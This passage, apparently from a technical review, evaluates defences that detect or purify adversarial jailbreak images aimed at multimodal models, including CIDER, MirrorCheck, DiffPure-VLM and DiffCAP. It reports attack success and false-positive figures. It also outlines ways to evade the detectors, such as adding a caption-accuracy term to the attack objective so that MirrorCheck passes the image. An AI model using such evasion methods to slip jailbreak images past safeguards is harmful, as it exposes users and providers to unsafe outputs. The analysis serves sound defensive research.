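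With the group's own detector, FlowGuard, 6.1% of Qi and colleagues' attacks still succeeded. FlowGuard runs the protected model three times: with the text alone, with the image and a neutral prompt, and with the real text and image together. It then checks whether the probabilities for the first word of the answer relate to each other in the usual way across the three runs, so it needs those probabilities but no hidden states. Yeon and colleagues also attacked FlowGuard adaptively, but they describe no such attack on CIDER.

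In Yeon and colleagues' tests, CIDER reduced accuracy much more on some sets of images than on others. Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 74.5% on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, and from 82.1% to 76.8% on MOSSBench, a set of harmless questions that models tend to refuse needlessly. On VizWiz, which contains low-quality photographs, it fell from 56.2% to 35.2%. Yeon and colleagues attribute this drop to reconstruction artefacts. CIDER gives the model the original image whenever it doesn't refuse, so artefacts can reduce accuracy only by causing false alarms. The 21-point loss therefore implies that CIDER refused at least 21% of the VizWiz questions.

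They measured CIDER's delay at 8.5 seconds, about eight times the original figure. This may be because they appear to have used Stable Diffusion v1.5, a large text-to-image model, as the denoiser. That choice might also explain why CIDER cut the success rate of FigStep, the attack that writes the request into the image, from 84.0% to 15.6%. The drop is surprising because a faithful denoiser should leave the writing readable, but Stable Diffusion v1.5 often garbles lettering, which could change the image's embedding enough for CIDER to flag it. Transcribing such images is a more direct check. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that safety filters that read only text blocked none of the harmful requests rendered in images, but blocked 67% to 90% of them once a multimodal model had transcribed the images. With transcription, the filters also blocked more harmless requests,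 an increase of 9 to 70 percentage points depending on the filter.

### How much of the effect needs a diffusion model?

Xu and colleagues also replaced the diffusion denoiser with non-local means, a conventional filter that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels whose surroundings look similar. This filter has no neural network and is not trained on natural images.

| Measure and filter | LLaVA-v1.5 | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen-VL | Average |
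|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, diffusion | 0.00% | 2.34% | 9.22% | 1.09% | **3.16%** |
| Attack success, non-local means | 8.12% | 2.56% | 9.06% | 0.78% | **5.13%** |
| MM-Vet score, diffusion | 19.1 | 12.7 | 13.0 | 29.2 | **18.5** |
| MM-Vet score, non-local means | 18.9 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 27.6 | **17.2** |

The diffusion denoiser has a lower average attack success rate only because of LLaVA-v1.5. Without that model, the averages are 4.2% for diffusion and 4.1% for non-local means. The advantage therefore depends on the unexplained zero. In the test by Yeon and colleagues, which used different requests, the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 under CIDER with a diffusion model was higher than the 8.12% here.

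A simple filter seems to stop these particular attacks nearly as well as the diffusion model. The diffusion model has a more consistent advantage on MM-Vet, where it scored 0.2 to 1.8 points higher on all four models. That would make sense if it preserves more of an ordinary photograph and so causes fewer false alarms. The comparison would be firmer with detection and false positive rates for both filters and a separate threshold for each, but Xu and colleagues don't report those rates or say whether they recalibrated the threshold.

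*DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) detects attack images without denoising them. It uses a Fourier transform to separate each image into coarse and fine patterns, then computes a score from the ratio of fine to coarse detail and how evenly the image's content spreads across the two. On 200 clean photographs and 200 images from Qi and colleagues' attack, with LLaVA-1.6 as the protected model, the score reached an AUROC of 0.873, close to JailGuard's 0.885. Adding a comparison between the image's encoder embeddings and those of 32 known attack images raised the AUROC to 0.952.

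Zhong and colleagues did not test CIDER, and their figures can't be compared with those of Liang and colleagues, because GradSafe scored 0.911 in one test and 0.768 in the other, even with the same model and type of attack. The 0.952 is probably somewhat inflated, because Zhong and colleagues chose the weighting of the two parts by how well it performed. A frequency detector can also pick up any systematic difference between two sets of files, such as resizing or compression, so it would need testing on clean photographs processed exactly like the attack images.

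## Can an image be checked by regenerating it from the model's own description?

CIDER compares an image with a cleaned copy of itself, and part of the attack can survive in that copy. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) instead has the multimodal model describe the image, uses a text-to-image diffusion model to generate a new picture from that description alone, and compares the two pictures. A short caption can't encode a pattern spread over 150,000 colour values, so the new picture doesn't contain the perturbation. But if the attack made the model describe something that isn't in the original image, the new picture will show that instead.

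### The procedure

For each image, MirrorCheck goes through four steps:

1. The multimodal model turns the image x into a text, usually a caption.
2. A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion v1.4, draws a new image x_gen from that text in 50 denoising steps.
3. An image encoder computes an embedding of each image.
4. If the cosine similarity of the two embeddings is below a threshold τ, the detector flags the image as an attack.

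Fares and colleagues set τ where the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate by the most, and they recommend recalibrating it for each combination of generator and encoder. This method does not limit the false positive rate, and unlike CIDER's calibration, it needs examples of attacks as well as clean images.

Comparing the image directly with the caption would avoid generating a second image, but Fares and colleagues decided against it because models that match images with text handle positions and verbs poorly. Such a model treats a caption rather like an unordered set of words, so it may hardly distinguish "a cup on a book" from "a book on a cup". When they tried the direct comparison with CLIP, a widely used pair of image and text encoders, it classified only 51% to 62% of images correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They instead compare the original image with the regenerated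 one, using embeddings rather than pixels because a new image of a dog on a beach will show a different dog on a different beach.

Comparing two images can also fail if the comparison uses the same encoder as the attacker. One of the tested attacks moves an image's embedding towards that of a target picture. In the attacker's encoder, the attacked image is close to the target, so it will also be close to an image regenerated from a description of the target. This may explain an odd result on UniDiffuser, a model that can caption and generate images. With the encoder ViT-B/32, attacked images had a higher average similarity (0.81) than clean ones (0.75), and accuracy was 37%, compared with 87% to 92% for four other encoders.

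A randomised version, Stochastic MirrorCheck, makes the encoder harder to target. For each image, it randomly picks one text-to-image model and one to ten encoders, adds a little noise to the encoders' weights and averages the similarities.

### Results on seven models

Fares and colleagues ran each experiment three times, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. The table gives the share of images each detector classified correctly. AttackVLM makes the model give a caption chosen by the attacker, using either an image optimised on another model (transfer) or repeated queries to the model itself. Attack-MMFM makes the correct answer less likely.

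| Model and attack | MirrorCheck | Stochastic MirrorCheck | CIDER | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser, AttackVLM (query) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| BLIP-2, AttackVLM (query) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Img2Prompt, AttackVLM (transfer) | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA, Attack-MMFM | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| OpenFlamingo, Attack-MMFM | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| MiniGPT-4, AttackVLM (transfer) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

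According to the paper's summary, MirrorCheck consistently outperforms the other methods, but the last three rows don't support this. It ties with JailGuard on LLaVA, loses to both other methods on OpenFlamingo and loses badly on MiniGPT-4. Of the models tested, those three are the most similar to the multimodal models that people chat with. The 0.85 on LLaVA is also the best result from 15 combinations of noise level and number of encoders, and the worst was 0.73.

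On MiniGPT-4, the attack only slightly reduced the similarity between the input image and the regenerated one. With one encoder and the least noise, clean images averaged 0.65 and attacked ones 0.57, compared with 0.73 and 0.38 for the query attack on BLIP-2. Fares and colleagues don't explain the difference. MiniGPT-4's answers may make poor prompts for a text-to-image model, or the attack may have changed few of its descriptions. CIDER scored 0.85 in the same test, which suggests that the perturbation was detectable even though it had little effect on the regenerated picture.

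False alarms are frequent. In the detailed results for the original version, the false positive rate, averaged over five encoders, ranged from about 9% to 22% on UniDiffuser, BLIP, BLIP-2 and Img2Prompt. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, as in the earlier example, even a 9% rate would produce about 90,000 false alarms per million inputs and fewer than 100 correct ones. Fares and colleagues report that accuracy rises as the share of clean images in the test grows to 99.9%, but this is weak reassurance because a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate on the same images.

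The check takes about 15 seconds per image on a single professional graphics card: 0.2 for the caption, 5 for the new image and 10 for the comparison. Fares and colleagues say that cutting the generation from 50 steps to 10 reduces the total to 1.2 seconds, with slightly worse detection. That total appears to omit the comparison, because the caption and a fifth of the original generation time already add up to 1.2 seconds. The true time for the fast version depends on how quickly the encoders can run the comparison.

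### Wrong descriptions and weakened refusals

The multimodal attacks in these tests all try to make the model misdescribe an image or answer questions about it incorrectly. If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that the model captions it "a plate of pasta", the text-to-image model generates an image of pasta. MirrorCheck then flags the photograph because the two images have low similarity.

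Now suppose the attacker alters a photograph of a lighthouse with Qi and colleagues' jailbreak method. The method's objective doesn't involve what the picture shows, so the model may well still describe it as "a lighthouse on a rocky coast". The picture regenerated from that description also shows a lighthouse, so the similarity is high and the altered image passes. When the user then asks for instructions for a crime, the model gives them.

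Some jailbreak images probably make the model's description inaccurate. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) says that jailbreak images, unlike its own perturbations, do not keep the model's answers faithful to the picture. If an image makes a model abusive in response to any question, the caption may also be inaccurate, which would give MirrorCheck a mismatch to detect.

MirrorCheck generates its image from the model's output, but in a chat that output may be "yes", a recipe or a refusal, none of which describes the uploaded image. A developer would have to request a separate description. But the result would then depend only on the uploaded image, so a service could check each upload once, which it can't do with CIDER.

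Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) independently tested MirrorCheck against six jailbreak methods and got mixed results. They report the test in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, which is closely related to their paper on unknown attacks. Two of the methods, Qi and colleagues' attack and UMK, optimise the image. Liang and colleagues describe UMK as perturbing the image and also adding an optimised prefix to the text. The table gives MirrorCheck's AUROC, for which guessing scores 0.5.

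| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 0.912 | 0.347 | 0.623 |
| UMK | 0.357 | 0.263 | 0.746 |
| Average of all six attacks | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.596 |

Averaged over the six attacks, MirrorCheck was little better than guessing on any of the three models. CIDER did no better, with average AUROCs of 0.443, 0.567 and 0.485. MirrorCheck's AUROC of 0.912 for one attack on LLaVA shows that regeneration can catch jailbreak images, perhaps because that attack disturbed LLaVA's descriptions. An AUROC below 0.5, as on Qwen2.5-VL, means that jailbreak images usually resembled their regenerated versions more closely than harmless images resembled theirs.

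That could happen if the jailbreak images show something simple. A single object on a plain background is easier to describe in a sentence and redraw than a crowded street. The similarity therefore partly measures how well words can capture an image. Reusing a few image files across the attack set, as CIDER's pilot did, could also skew the result.

### An attacker who knows about the check

Fares and colleagues argue that their detector leaves an adaptive attacker with two conflicting goals. The attacker wants the model to give a false description, but also needs the image generated from that description to resemble the attacked image.

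An attacker who optimises an image against Stochastic MirrorCheck needs gradients through the whole chain, but the chain includes text, which is made of separate words and can't change smoothly. To get around this, a small network was trained to convert the captioning model's internal vectors directly into the vectors that Stable Diffusion uses as a prompt. The attack then optimised the image through the whole chain for 100 steps at a budget of 8/255, averaging over the chain's randomness. Stochastic MirrorCheck still classified about 95% of inputs correctly with three encoders at the two lower noise levels, and more than 98% with seven or more encoders at every noise level.

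The test used only ten image-target pairs. Even if the detector caught all ten, as many as 26% of such attacks could get through, by the calculation used earlier for CIDER's five clean photographs. Small adaptive tests have been misleading before in work on diffusion purification.

A different objective in the paper's appendix already gave a less favourable result. When the attacker knew every encoder, accuracy without noise in the weights was 55% with one encoder and 75% with five. With noise, it was 50% with one and 85% with five. The 50% is no better than guessing, and the 85% is well below the main result, though Fares and colleagues describe the accuracy as high. All the figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests about twenty inputs per setting.

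A jailbreak attacker doesn't face the conflict on which this robustness rests. A correct description does no harm to the jailbreak, so the attacker can aim for both at once by adding one term to Qi and colleagues' objective:

−log p(correct description | x′, "describe this image")

Minimising this term keeps the caption accurate, and the attacker doesn't have to compute a gradient through the text-to-image model. It may weaken the jailbreak, but *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* suggests that an image can steer the model's behaviour and still be described accurately. Its perturbed images made LLaVA answer in Spanish, in French or in the style of Harry Potter, while the answers still reflected what the pictures showed. Attacking MirrorCheck this way would be a better test of its value against jailbreaks than either of the published adaptive tests.

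### Comparing the answers before and after denoising

A simpler design runs the protected model on the original input and on a denoised copy, then raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. *MDD* (2025) uses this rule for speaker verification, in which a system scores how well a voice matches a claimed identity. If the original recording scores s and the purified one scores s′, the detector computes

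d = |s − s′|

and flags the recording if d exceeds a threshold. The designers set the threshold on clean recordings alone, at the lowest value that keeps false positives within a chosen limit.

A multimodal model produces text rather than one score, so a developer would have to decide what to compare. One option is the probability that the answer begins with a refusal. If a jailbreak image makes the model comply and the denoised copy restores the refusal, the outputs differ sharply and the service can block the request. For an ordinary photograph, the two answers should be similar, and the service can return the one based on the original.

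This rule checks directly whether the model complies, so it could still catch an attack when the model captions the image correctly. Like JailGuard, it fails when the model complies every time. That would happen whenever the jailbreak survives denoising, as many did in the pilot by Xu and colleagues.

*MDD* concerns audio, so its result may not hold for jailbreak images. The nearest evidence in Fares and colleagues' paper concerns images that make a model misdescribe them. They adapted an older method that compares the captions of the original image and a simplified copy, and it classified only 51% to 65% of images correctly. JailGuard, which alters the images differently, classified 79% to 89% correctly. How well comparing answers works therefore seems to depend heavily on how the copies differ from the original and how the detector measures disagreement. Fares and colleagues also report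 62% to 83% for DiffPure, but don't explain how they turned this purifier into a detector.

### Using the diffusion model as the measuring instrument

Some detectors don't use the protected model. Instead, they use what a diffusion model has learned about natural images to measure how unusual an image is. The published tests of the three detectors below used attacks on image classifiers, not jailbreaks.

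*DiffDefense* (2023) measures the reconstruction error, which is the difference between an image and the diffusion model's rebuilt version of it. Attacked images had larger errors, and the AUROC was between 0.99 and 1 against five standard attacks. The diffusion model and the classifier were trained on the same data, which makes clean test images unusually easy to rebuild. A service that accepts any upload would also receive screenshots, drawings and scanned forms, which may be harder to rebuild. *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) passes clean and attacked images through a diffusion model and trains a supervised classifier to tell the results apart, which requires a collection of known attacks.

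The most thoroughly tested of these statistics is the expected perturbation score, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, base on the network's estimate of which direction would make a noisy image more typical. The technical name for that direction is the score, the gradient of the log probability density. A single score varies too much with the noise level to be reliable, so the method adds noise at many levels and averages:

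S(x) = average of ∇ log p_t(x_t) over noise levels t from 0 to T

x_t is the image with noise at level t, and p_t is the distribution of natural images with that much noise. The detector then measures how far S(x) is from the same quantity for a set of natural images.

Zhang and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which natural images follow a Gaussian distribution with variance σ². In the notation used earlier for DiffPure, a perturbation δ shifts the score by an amount of size

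δ / (ασ² + 1 − α)

The shift grows with the perturbation and, if σ² is below 1, shrinks as the noise increases. This detector needs noise low enough to leave the attack visible, unlike purification, which must add enough to hide the attack from the denoiser. For ImageNet photographs, Zhang and colleagues used the lowest 50 of 1,000 noise levels, equivalent to stopping at t* = 0.05. The method never generates an image, so it avoids the long denoising pass.

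At a budget of 4/255, the AUROC on ImageNet rounded to 1.0000 against all twelve attacks. At 1/255 it ranged from 0.955 to nearly 1. Each figure comes from 500 attacked images and 500 natural ones, so, as in CIDER's pilot, the test can't measure a very low false positive rate. The check took 2.4 seconds per photograph. It also relied on attack data, because the distance measure included a neural network trained on 20,000 attacked images from two simple attacks, but it generalised to the other ten.

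Zhang and colleagues ran an adaptive test on the small CIFAR-10 images, in which the attacker tried both to fool the classifier and to keep the detector's distance low. As they increased the weight on evading the detector, its AUROC fell from 1.0 to about 0.915, but the attack's success against the classifier also fell, from 96% to 4%. Their default attack takes only five optimisation steps, and they don't mention using more for this test. A longer search might find images that are better at both fooling the classifier and evading the detector.

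This detector might catch jailbreak images made without regard to it more easily than the attacks in these tests. Qi and colleagues' smallest budget, 16/255, is four times the one that already gave near-perfect separation, and the expected shift grows in proportion to the budget. A correct caption wouldn't hide the pattern, because the statistic depends only on the pixels. Harmless uploads would be harder to handle, because the detector flags whatever differs from its natural images. Heavy compression, film grain or a screenshot of a spreadsheet might differ from ImageNet photographs more than a faint perturbation does. A useful trial would need such files among its clean examples and jailbreak images among its attacks.

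## What happens when the model answers from the cleaned image instead?

If a service refuses the requests its detector flags, some honest users get no answer. The service could instead have the multimodal model answer flagged requests from a cleaned copy of the image, or it could purify every upload and do without a detector.

### CIDER without refusals

CIDER-de is a version of Xu and colleagues' detector, CIDER, in which the model answers flagged requests from a denoised image. It avoided nearly all of CIDER's drop in MM-Vet score but lost much of CIDER's protection. Xu and colleagues plot these results without giving exact numbers, and they don't specify which of the seven denoised versions the model receives. The attacker in this test did not know about the denoiser.

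A model may still give a harmful answer after denoising because part of the adversarial pattern survived, or because it would have complied without the pattern. Xu and colleagues concluded that part of the pattern survived when many denoised images in their pilot still worked as jailbreaks. But LLaVA-v1.5 complied with about 59% of harmful requests even with Weng and colleagues' blank image, so many would have succeeded even with a perfect purifier. To separate the two explanations, Xu and colleagues would have needed to report how often the same requests succeeded with their five clean photographs.

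Suppose a detector flags a share d of attacks, and the model gives harmful answers to a share s of those when it receives the cleaned image. Answering from the cleaned image instead of refusing then raises the attack success rate by d × s. With d = 0.80 and s = 0.59, the increase is 47 percentage points, even if cleaning removes the whole adversarial pattern. The rate rises because a refusal blocks every flagged attack, while cleaning can at best return the model to how it behaves with a harmless image, which for LLaVA-v1.5 is not very safe.

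Qi and colleagues tried purifying jailbreak images from their own attack with DiffPure in 2023, before CIDER. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as evidence that DiffPure does not fully counteract adversarial perturbations in multimodal models.

### What the denoiser leaves behind

Wang and colleagues argue that the protection is incomplete because a short diffusion pass doesn't remove all of the perturbation, but turns what remains into something close to Gaussian noise. This would be harmless if multimodal models coped well with Gaussian noise, so the team tested three models on images with added noise that had a standard deviation of about a tenth of the pixel range.

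| Model | MM-Vet score, clean | MM-Vet score, noisy | Toxic continuations, clean | Toxic continuations, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 59.9 | 54.4 | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 33.0 | 31.3 | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 26.7 | 24.0 | 34.8% | 44.1% |

The right-hand columns come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic continuations. Wang and colleagues used 1,200 of the harder ones and counted a continuation as toxic if an automatic classifier scored it above 0.5 on any of six kinds of toxicity. This measures rude, hateful or threatening text, not whether the model would give instructions for a crime. Newer models had the same weakness. With stronger noise (70/255), the share of toxic continuations rose from 36.8% to 46.1% on Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 45.4% to 48.5% on LLaMA-3.2-Vision.

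Wang and colleagues tested the claim about Gaussian noise by subtracting the clean original from the purified attack image and examining the distribution of the differences. They measured the kurtosis, which reflects how common extreme values are and equals 3 for a Gaussian, and the average gap between the quantiles of the differences and those of a Gaussian. They counted the differences as Gaussian-like if the kurtosis was between 3 and 6 and the gap was at most 0.01. Some settings between 50 and 150 of the diffusion model's 1,000 steps (t* = 0.05 to 0.15) met both conditions. At a budget of 64/255, 50 steps were not enough.

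These conditions are fairly loose, since a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values much more often than a Gaussian does, has a kurtosis of exactly 6. More seriously, neither statistic depends on where in the image the differences occur. Shuffling the differences among the pixels would destroy any adversarial pattern but leave both statistics unchanged. The differences could therefore pass the test and still contain a pattern spread across neighbouring pixels, the kind Kassis and colleagues expect to survive purification.

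Wang and colleagues also compared embeddings from MiniGPT-4's image encoder. The purified image's embedding was closer than the attacked image's to that of a clean image with Gaussian noise added. This is better evidence because the encoder does respond to spatial patterns, but some of the attack could remain in the purified image.

The most informative evidence comes from giving MiniGPT-4 attack images cleaned with DiffPure, with no other defence. The table shows the percentage of its continuations that were toxic. With a harmless image, 34.8% were toxic.

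| Perturbation budget | Not purified | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 45.0% | 37.6% | 37.7% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 45.5% | 43.8% | 42.3% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 44.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% |

In most settings, purification reduced the share of toxic responses to 42–46%, close to the 44.1% produced by random noise alone. Either part of the attack survived, or the purified images disrupted the model much as noise does.

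The breakdown by type of toxicity favours general disruption, like that caused by random noise, as the explanation for the toxicity that remains after purification. At 64/255, attacks on identity groups appeared in 15.9% of continuations before purification and 2.9% after 50 steps, compared with 2.7% for a harmless image. Such attacks were a main theme of the sentences used to create Qi and colleagues' images, so the effect most specific to these images had almost gone. Profanity fell only to 32.2%, well above the 25.1% for a harmless image but near the 31.2% for random noise.

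Wang and colleagues purified harmless images only after adding noise to them. A useful control would be to run ordinary photographs through DiffPure with no noise added beforehand. If those purified photographs also led the model to produce toxic text in about 44% of cases, purifying every upload would make its answers to honest users worse.

### Training the model to tolerate the noise

Wang and colleagues propose DiffPure-VLM, a defence that combines DiffPure with a multimodal model fine-tuned on noisy images. The training set contains 4,467 general questions and 2,000 safety examples. Half of the safety examples pair a request with a related image. The other half were originally text-only, and the researchers attached unrelated photographs to 500 of them because an adversarial image often has nothing to do with the request. They added Gaussian noise of varying strength to training images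 70% of the time. They trained mainly the image encoder, and training took about three hours on one graphics card.

Even without an attack, the fine-tuning reduced the share of toxic continuations from 50.5% to 29.9% on InternVL2, from 57.7% to 43.6% on LLaVA-v1.5 and from 34.8% to 16.0% on MiniGPT-4. MM-Vet scores fell by 3.7 points on InternVL2 and 2.7 points on LLaVA-v1.5, and rose by 0.2 points on MiniGPT-4. The next table gives the share of toxic continuations for the fine-tuned models under attack.

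| Fine-tuned model | Harmless image | Budget | Attack, not purified | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 29.9% | 16/255 | 72.5% | 31.4% | 28.2% |
| InternVL2 | 29.9% | 32/255 | 70.6% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| InternVL2 | 29.9% | 64/255 | 57.3% | 40.9% | 35.7% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 43.6% | 16/255 | 62.6% | 42.7% | 42.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 43.6% | 32/255 | 62.5% | 43.9% | 44.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 43.6% | 64/255 | 57.5% | 42.1% | 40.5% |
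| MiniGPT-4 | 16.0% | 16/255 | 47.4% | 16.0% | 15.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 16.0% | 32/255 | 53.7% | 13.6% | 15.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 16.0% | 64/255 | 60.2% | 30.3% | 10.6% |

Fine-tuning alone did not stop the attacks. Adding purification brought the share of toxic responses close to the level for harmless images, except at 64/255 on InternVL2 and MiniGPT-4, where 50 steps were too few. On the usual noise schedule, the noise after 50 steps is about a third of the largest change a 64/255 budget allows, and after 150 steps it is still slightly smaller.

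Continuing to 150 steps changed the results for InternVL2 and LLaVA-v1.5 by less than two percentage points in either direction. On MiniGPT-4, it reduced the toxic share to 9.8% at 16/255 and 11.9% at 32/255. Wang and colleagues recommend 100 steps as a compromise between protection and speed.

Without purification, the attacks on InternVL2 and LLaVA-v1.5 became weaker as the perturbation budget grew. A well-optimised attack should work at least as well at 64/255 as at 16/255, because the larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does. The search evidently missed stronger images, so the results at 64/255 may make the defence look better than it is. Wang and colleagues report no attack optimised through the purifier, so none of these results measures protection against an attacker who knows about the purifier.

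Wang and colleagues compared 50-step DiffPure with JailGuard on two fine-tuned versions of LLaVA, at a perturbation budget of 32/255. On their own version, the share of toxic continuations was 62.5% with no further defence, 48.9% with JailGuard and 43.9% with DiffPure. On a version trained with VLGuard, an older safety dataset, the figures were 70.4%, 52.1% and 51.1%. The two defences differed by only one point on the VLGuard version, but attacks on identity groups appeared in 12.5% of continuations with JailGuard and 3.4% with DiffPure. They don't give a false positive rate for JailGuard, so the comparison doesn't show how many harmless requests it would have refused.

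### Stopping when the embedding settles

Both CIDER-de and DiffPure-VLM leave the amount of noise to the developer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, describe DiffCAP, a purifier that chooses the amount for each image:

1. It computes the image's embedding with a CLIP encoder.
2. It adds a little noise, raising t* by 0.01, and computes the embedding again.
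3. If the cosine similarity of the two latest embeddings is below 0.96, it adds more noise and repeats the comparison.
4. Once the similarity reaches 0.96, a diffusion model denoises the image and the multimodal model answers from the result.

The idea is that the first additions of noise disrupt the adversarial pattern and change the embedding a lot, whereas later additions change it less. To set the threshold, Fu and colleagues added noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the step-to-step similarities of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, then took the average similarity for the clean images. DiffCAP needed about two-thirds fewer diffusion steps than DiffPure at t* = 0.075, and took 1.1 seconds per image instead of 2.3.

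Fu and colleagues also prove that enough noise restores an attacked image's correct label, but the proof requires far more noise than DiffCAP usually adds. The theorem's limit depends on σ, the noise relative to the faded image, which equals √((1 − α)/α). If the classifier labels a noised clean image correctly 97.7% of the time and no other label exceeds 2.3%, the theorem covers perturbations whose length (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is below 2σ. At t* = 0.025, about a third of DiffPure's level, 2σ is roughly 0.19. Changing every colour value of a 224 by 224 picture by 2/255 produces a perturbation of length about 6.1, which the theorem doesn't cover at that noise level, so the case for DiffCAP depends on its experiments.

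In a small jailbreak experiment, Fu and colleagues ran Qi and colleagues' attack on MiniGPT-4 13B at 16/255, with 40 harmful prompts. The model gave 16 harmful answers with a clean image, 24 with the attack image and 14 after DiffCAP. The largest change was for crime prompts, where the counts were 6, 12 and 5 out of 13. These results suggest that DiffCAP removed most of the attack's effect, but with only 40 prompts, the true success rate after DiffCAP could be anywhere from about 22% to 50%. The model still complied with more than a third of the harmful prompts after purification, which shows the limit on what purification can do. The attacker did not know about DiffCAP, and Fu and colleagues state that benchmarking it against jailbreaks was outside the scope of their work.

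DiffCAP was tested against attackers who knew about it, but only on captioning and visual question answering. The attacker ran the whole purifier on each image but computed gradients as if it had returned the image unchanged. In a stronger version, the attacker averaged the gradients over three random runs. LLaVA-1.5's captions for COCO, a standard set of photographs, were scored with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the score fell only from 122.2 for purified clean images to 115.9, or 114.9 with averaging.

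On OpenFlamingo, another multimodal model, averaging made the attack less effective on both captioning sets. The COCO score was 79.9 without averaging and 83.4 with it. Random variation might explain this, since each test used 100 images, or the optimisation may not have found the strongest attacks. Better gradients greatly reduced DiffPure's measured robustness on image classifiers, so the gradient approximation could matter here too.

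An attacker who knows the stopping rule may also be able to exploit it by making an image whose embedding settles quickly, so that it receives little noise. Fu and colleagues don't describe an attack that tries this. They set a minimum noise level of t* = 0.04 for budgets above 4/255, which would limit the problem, but a real service doesn't know the attacker's budget, so it would have to apply that minimum to every image.

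### Training the denoiser on attacks

The diffusion models in DiffPure and DiffCAP were trained on natural images, never on adversarial ones. *CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) instead fine-tunes the denoiser on pairs of attacked images and their clean originals. It starts from InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion that edits a picture according to a written instruction. During training, noise is added to a compressed representation of the clean original, and the network learns to predict the added noise, guided by the attacked image and an instruction to remove adversarial noise. Once trained, the network generates a clean version of an attacked image. *CODEFEND* also uses a language model to write a protective prefix for the user's question.

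Zhu and colleagues tested CoDefend on captioning and visual question answering, against attacks that make a model misdescribe an image or give a caption the attacker chose. They didn't test harmful requests and report no attack that takes the purifier into account, so their results concern image quality and accuracy more than jailbreaks.

One test evaluated the CoDefend denoiser on an attack that makes the model produce a chosen caption, after training it on a different attack. Without a defence, the caption attack succeeded on 77% to 98% of images, depending on the model. Both DiffPure and the CoDefend denoiser reduced its success to zero. Training on pairs helped in some of the question-answering tests. On BLIP, accuracy was 53.5% without purification, 74.8% with DiffPure and 89.0% with the CoDefend denoiser. On MiniGPT-4, DiffPure did slightly better, with 76.8% accuracy compared with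 74.8% for the CoDefend denoiser.

A denoiser trained this way may also depend on its training examples, and a jailbreak image made with a perturbation limit of 64/255, or with no limit, could contain patterns unlike those in the training pairs. Testing the denoiser on such images with harmful requests would show whether it provides any protection against jailbreaks as well as better picture quality.

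### What more noise costs the user

A diffusion model can't distinguish adversarial details from useful ones with certainty. More noise covers more of the attack, but it also covers small lettering and other fine features, which the denoiser can then only estimate. The scores below, measured by Fu and colleagues for LLaVA-1.5 on unattacked images, show that this affects some tasks more than others. TextVQA questions require reading text in a photograph.

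| Task | No purifier | DiffPure, t* = 0.075 | DiffCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA, accuracy | 37.1% | 20.9% | 28.3% |
| VQAv2, accuracy | 74.5% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 115.5 | 106.5 | 120.4 |

DiffPure reduced the model's accuracy by 44% on text questions but by only 10% on general questions about photographs. With less noise, DiffCAP limited these losses to 24% and 6%. None of these tests measured faces separately, but recognizing a small face in a group photograph, like reading text, depends on fine detail, so accuracy would probably fall more for small faces than for large objects.

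In another comparison, on COCO captions, DiffPure's lighter noise setting (t* = 0.020) worked better than its heavier one (t* = 0.075) against small perturbations but worse against the largest. At t* = 0.020, DiffPure scored 5 to 6 CIDEr points below DiffCAP for budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, and 18 points below it at 8/255. At t* = 0.075, it scored 11 to 12 points below DiffCAP at all three budgets. The attacker knew about the purifier only in the 8/255 test, which may partly explain why the results changed at that budget.

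JPEG compression, a much lighter form of cleaning, preserved text better. With a trained JPEG layer, which took about 0.01 seconds, LLaVA-1.5 had 34.6% accuracy on unattacked TextVQA images. But when an attacker who did not know about the cleaning attacked COCO images at 16/255, the model's caption score was only 5.0 with this layer, compared with 100.0 with DiffPure and 109.7 with DiffCAP.

Zhu and colleagues used a CLIP-based score to measure how much the defenses degraded captions of unattacked images. On LLaVA-1.5, DiffPure lowered the score by 16.5% and the CoDefend denoiser lowered it by 4.4%. Training on pairs may therefore ease the trade-off for ordinary images, at least when the attacks resemble those in the training set.

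The trade-off is harder for jailbreaks, where attackers can make large changes to the image. The 100 steps that Wang and colleagues recommend correspond to t* = 0.10, which adds more noise than the setting at which LLaVA-1.5 lost nearly half its accuracy on text questions. Their diffusion model also works at 256 by 256 pixels, so the program shrinks larger images before purification and enlarges them afterwards. Small print in a scanned form or a web page could disappear before any noise is added. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that resizing may introduce artefacts, but they don't report MM-Vet scores for purified images.

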